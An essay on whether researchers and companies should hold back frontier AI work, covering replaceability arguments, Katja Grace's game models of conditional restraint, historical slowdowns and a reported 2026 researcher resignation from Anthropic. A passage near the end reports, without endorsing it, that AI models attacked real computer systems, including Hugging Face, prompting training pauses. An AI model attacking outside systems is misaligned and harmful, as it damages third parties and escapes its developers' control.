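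Another objection, from complicity, is that taking part in a wrong makes a person responsible even if it would have happened anyway. 80,000 Hours gives the example of shooting someone just before a hitman does, which is still wrong although the outcome is the same. By this reasoning, a researcher who thinks a project is reckless has a reason not to work on it even if the replacement share is 1.

Integrity is a much better reason to refuse when no one else suffers as a result. In a famous example by Williams, soldiers are about to shoot 20 prisoners but will free 19 if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should, though he denied that the choice was as simple as counting lives.

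### Taking the job in order to do good

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), William MacAskill uses replaceability to defend some controversial jobs. In his example, Sophie could save ten lives a week as a charity worker, but her replacement might save nine. If she instead took a job that paid $150,000 a year and donated two-thirds of her salary, she could pay two charity workers $50,000 each. The person who would otherwise have had that job probably wouldn't have donated much.

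MacAskill argues that this can apply even to an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she declines the job, someone else will take it, produce the same emissions and collect the salary. He compares such cases to that of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another owner would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill doesn't defend working as a hitman or a concentration camp guard. He also warns that people may burn out in jobs they hate or lose their ideals under the influence of their colleagues.

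The petrochemical case depends on almost all the harm happening without the engineer, which MacAskill assumes but doesn't measure. Elsewhere in the paper, he guesses conservatively that half of what a charity worker achieves would happen without them. If the same were true of the engineer, half the harm from her work would happen only because she took the job, and her donations would have to outweigh that half. Sophie's difference of one life a week isn't small either, at about 50 lives a year.

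80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, admitted in 2015 that it had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view of replaceability and used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It now warns that such work can damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to take similar jobs.

### Holding back so that others follow

A company that holds back can also change what its competitors do, for example by showing that a precaution is practical. If Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next one and still keeps up with its rivals, those rivals will find it harder to argue that a law requiring a wait would ruin them.

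A developer can also offer to hold back if others do the same. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes a game that shows why this might work. Two developers each decide whether to build a dangerous AI. A developer that builds loses 1 unit. If either builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which each loses 10. If there is no disaster and only one has built, it takes 10 from the other. The table shows a developer's average outcome.

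| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Developer builds | −1 | −6 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, and this holds for any chance of disaster between 45 and 90 percent if the other payoffs stay the same. Below 45 percent, a developer should always build, and above 90 percent, it should never build.

If a developer holds back whatever its rival does, it risks losing 10 instead of 6. It can avoid that risk by promising to hold back only if the rival does too. If the rival refuses, both build, and the developer is no worse off than in a race. If the rival accepts, both hold back and get 0. This can work even when the chance of disaster is only 10 percent, because both would still lose 2 each if they built. But each developer must be able to check what the other is doing in time to respond.

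An offer to hold back if others do the same doesn't slow a technology until someone accepts it. A company might make its offer more believable by first taking a small step alone, such as admitting outside evaluators or briefly delaying a model. It would give up much less this way than by stopping altogether.

Restraint can also spread without an agreement. Grace points out that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even though many people find them beautiful. No agreement forbids it, but it would look odd. If dangerous AI research became disreputable, some researchers would avoid it without checking what competitors were doing. Public refusals can help create such a norm because, as Glover writes, "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

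Employees can also press for a common rule without leaving. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. One signature makes little difference, but together they made it harder to claim that everyone in the industry wanted to go as fast as possible.

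### Leaving the lead to someone worse

The main argument against holding back alone is that the most careful people are the most likely to do it. Grace describes the blogger Scott Alexander's version, in which criticism of AI development mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, and reckless ones develop the technology first.

Williams also describes George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job making them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with much more enthusiasm. The replacement share is then above 1, and George's refusal leads to more weapons. An AI company that considers its rivals careless will think it is in George's position.

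Grace challenges this with a model in which one developer puts everything into speed and the other decides how much to put into safety. If the second developer puts everything into safety, its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to zero, but half the benefit of its safety work also reaches the rival. If an unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival is somewhat more likely than the second developer to misuse a safe one, the second developer should still put everything into safety, because it is better off if the rival wins with a fairly safe AI than if it wins with an unsafe one.

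That result depends on the rival using the research. If the rival ignored all of it, the careful developer would have given up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Grace says her models probably aren't very good and that their results change with the inputs. Still, the models do show that having a less careful rival isn't always a reason to race.

A company that holds back can also lose influence. If it falls far behind, it may have less say over industry standards and no access to the strongest models for its safety research. Similarly, an employee who resigns can no longer object to a bad decision before the company makes it. But people who stay may overestimate their influence because it gives them a reason to keep an interesting, well-paid job. MacAskill suggests that people who fear being corrupted should declare their intentions publicly. An employee at an AI company could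 similarly say in advance which decisions would make them leave.

### Is slowing AI hopeless?

Grace thinks people give up on slowing AI too easily. She argues that the world often holds back valuable technologies over safety or ethics, and her examples include nuclear power and genetically modified food. The US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments in the 1970s.

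Even without opposition, valuable work can wait for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, so they count a temporary delay as no delay and call a rule worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. The 90 percent example shows why this is a mistake.

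Grace's cases are better evidence that societies can slow a technology than that one company can. The vaccine ban was a government rule, and the geneticists acted together. Penicillin may have been delayed because few people realised its value, which is hardly true of AI. Grace was also writing in December 2022, before most of the current investment in AI.

People who build frontier AI often defend their work by saying that others will build it anyway, as Amodei did in January. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues instead that making future AI safe will take more powerful AI. But he also supports voluntary slowdowns and binding rules, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

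### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he chose for its reputation for safety. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he had moved to safety research a week before he quit. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his account, Anthropic's staff understand the danger but believe that no rival would be as responsible, so they have to get there first.

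Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that competitive pressure would lead companies to cut corners. He also thought that "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pressing ahead.

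Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

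Coxon, Hubinger and Marks seem to agree about the danger, so the dispute over working at an AI company is largely about where a worried person can do the most good. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, far more attention than he was likely to get by raising the same concerns at work. But it was persuasive partly because Hubinger and Marks confirmed it, and they were harder to dismiss because they still worked there. Speaking publicly without resigning may keep some of the benefits of both choices, at least for people senior enough to get away with it.

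It's unclear whether the resignation slowed anything. Fortune counts it as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from frontier companies since 2023, and the race has continued. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated attacks by their models on real computer systems. But OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released on 28 August. Amodei's essay on pacing appeared in the same month as Coxon's post, but the attacks and the July letter had already put pressure on the companies.

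Like other specialists, Coxon may be hard to replace if he leaves the field for good, but if he joins a rival, his work continues there.

Coxon didn't suggest that resignations would be enough. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* quotes his view that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more feasible. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He therefore resigned partly to bring about a common rule.

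### A prediction that helps to make itself true

Coxon also asked researchers at AI companies whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. If they all put their heads down, it will happen anyway, partly because they kept working on it.

The same can happen between companies. In Grace's game with a 50 percent chance of disaster, a developer does better by building if it thinks its rival is more than 20 percent likely to build. If both developers put that likelihood at 10 percent, both hold back. If speeches about an unstoppable race then persuade them that it is 30 percent, both build, and each sees the other building and concludes that the speeches were right.

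In explaining their own decisions, company leaders can add to the expectation that others will carry on. For example, when Amodei used the "someone else will" argument in January, competitors could infer that Anthropic had no plans to stop.

Sometimes rivals will carry on whatever anyone believes. A government determined to win no matter what will keep building even if every rival stops, and a company would be wrong to ignore this. But rivals who would stop if others did can look just as determined while everyone is racing. An offer to stop if they do, on terms they could verify, would help distinguish the two kinds of rival, but a company that assumes nobody will ever accept has no reason to make one.
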